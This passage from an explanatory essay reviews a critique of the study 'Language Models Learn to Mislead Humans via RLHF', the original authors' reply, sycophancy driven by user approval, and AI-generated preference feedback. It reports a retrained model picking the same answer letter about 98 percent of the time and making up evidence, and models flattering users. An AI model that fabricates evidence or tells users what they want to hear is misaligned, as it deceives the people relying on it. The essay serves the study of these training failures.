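Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found a problem in the code when they tried to build on this work. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they reported that the software for the reading task had cut each passage to its first few hundred tokens before giving it to the model in training. The reward models had not received the passage at all. When the researchers used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, it classified 86 to 88 percent of them as lacking enough information to answer the question.

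A reward model that is not given the story can't determine which answer is right, so it can only score how convincing an argument sounds. A policy that is given a tenth of the story usually can't find the right answer either. Chandna and colleagues found that when they repeated the training, the model chose the same answer letter about 98 percent of the time and made up evidence for it.

They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the full passages, a newer model that could read them, and an instruction to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50. When they restored the shortened passages and kept the other changes, the model learned very little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original result therefore seems to depend on details of the setup, although the missing text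 affected accuracy most.

The original researchers replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on LessWrong. They said common training software shortens long inputs, and that companies without the computing power of OpenAI or Anthropic may have to do the same. They had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model, because people with limited time cannot check a long article either.

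The second point is reasonable for people, who would have to read more than 1,000 words a minute to get through 5,000 tokens in three minutes. But the policy had no such time limit, and a developer who wanted correct answers would let it read the story. The paper had also presented its set-up as standard practice without mentioning either restriction.

The critique does not refute all of the evidence. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, in which people who had the full passage accepted more wrong answers after training. They re-ran only one of the three versions, because each run took eight powerful processors about three days. In the programming task, the software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, a less severe fault. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of that result. However, the programming result is based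 on only ten students and was barely statistically significant. Its reward also came from a program, so it is indirect evidence about human feedback.

The experiment is better evidence about what happens when neither the policy nor the reward model can find the right answer. Training can then only reward persuasion. Today's developers can usually avoid this by supplying the missing text, but they may not be able to if a future system works on problems that no one knows how to check, the case that worried Christiano and Casper's group.

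### Flattery and feedback from users

The critics of the experiment accepted the general danger. Chandna and colleagues wrote that training on human feedback clearly gives models an incentive to mislead people, and that this had already happened in commercial systems. They attributed those cases to feedback from users rather than from paid labelers. Labelers follow written instructions and researchers can check their work, whereas users may approve of a reply just because they enjoyed it, and no one checks whether it was true.

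A model can win users' approval by telling them what they already believe or want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. Pretrained models also do this, and it can get worse as models grow. Casper and colleagues found that RLHF had not eliminated sycophancy and sometimes made it stronger, but in 2023 they considered it unclear how much of it RLHF caused. If users' approval is the main source, developers can reduce sycophancy by giving that approval less weight, but they would not eliminate it, because labelers can like flattery too.

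### Where the preferences come from now

Developers also increasingly use AI systems to supply the preference judgments for training. Kaufmann and colleagues describe reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a pretrained model makes the comparisons that people used to make. Christiano recalled that his team had discussed this possibility at the time. If a model could predict what people would prefer without special training, developers would no longer need to collect new labels.

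AI feedback is cheaper than human feedback, but it still depends on people, who write the judging model's instructions and produced the text it learned from. AI judgements also differ from human ones. Casper and colleagues cite three sets of experiments in which people disagreed with AI feedback in up to 10, 22 and 46 percent of cases. Supposedly human feedback can also come from AI, since some people hired to give it now ask a chatbot to do the work.

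Some developers have replaced preferences with fixed rules for tasks whose answers a program can check, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero's reasoning. DeepSeek still used reward models to score R1's helpfulness and safety, for which it had no such rules.
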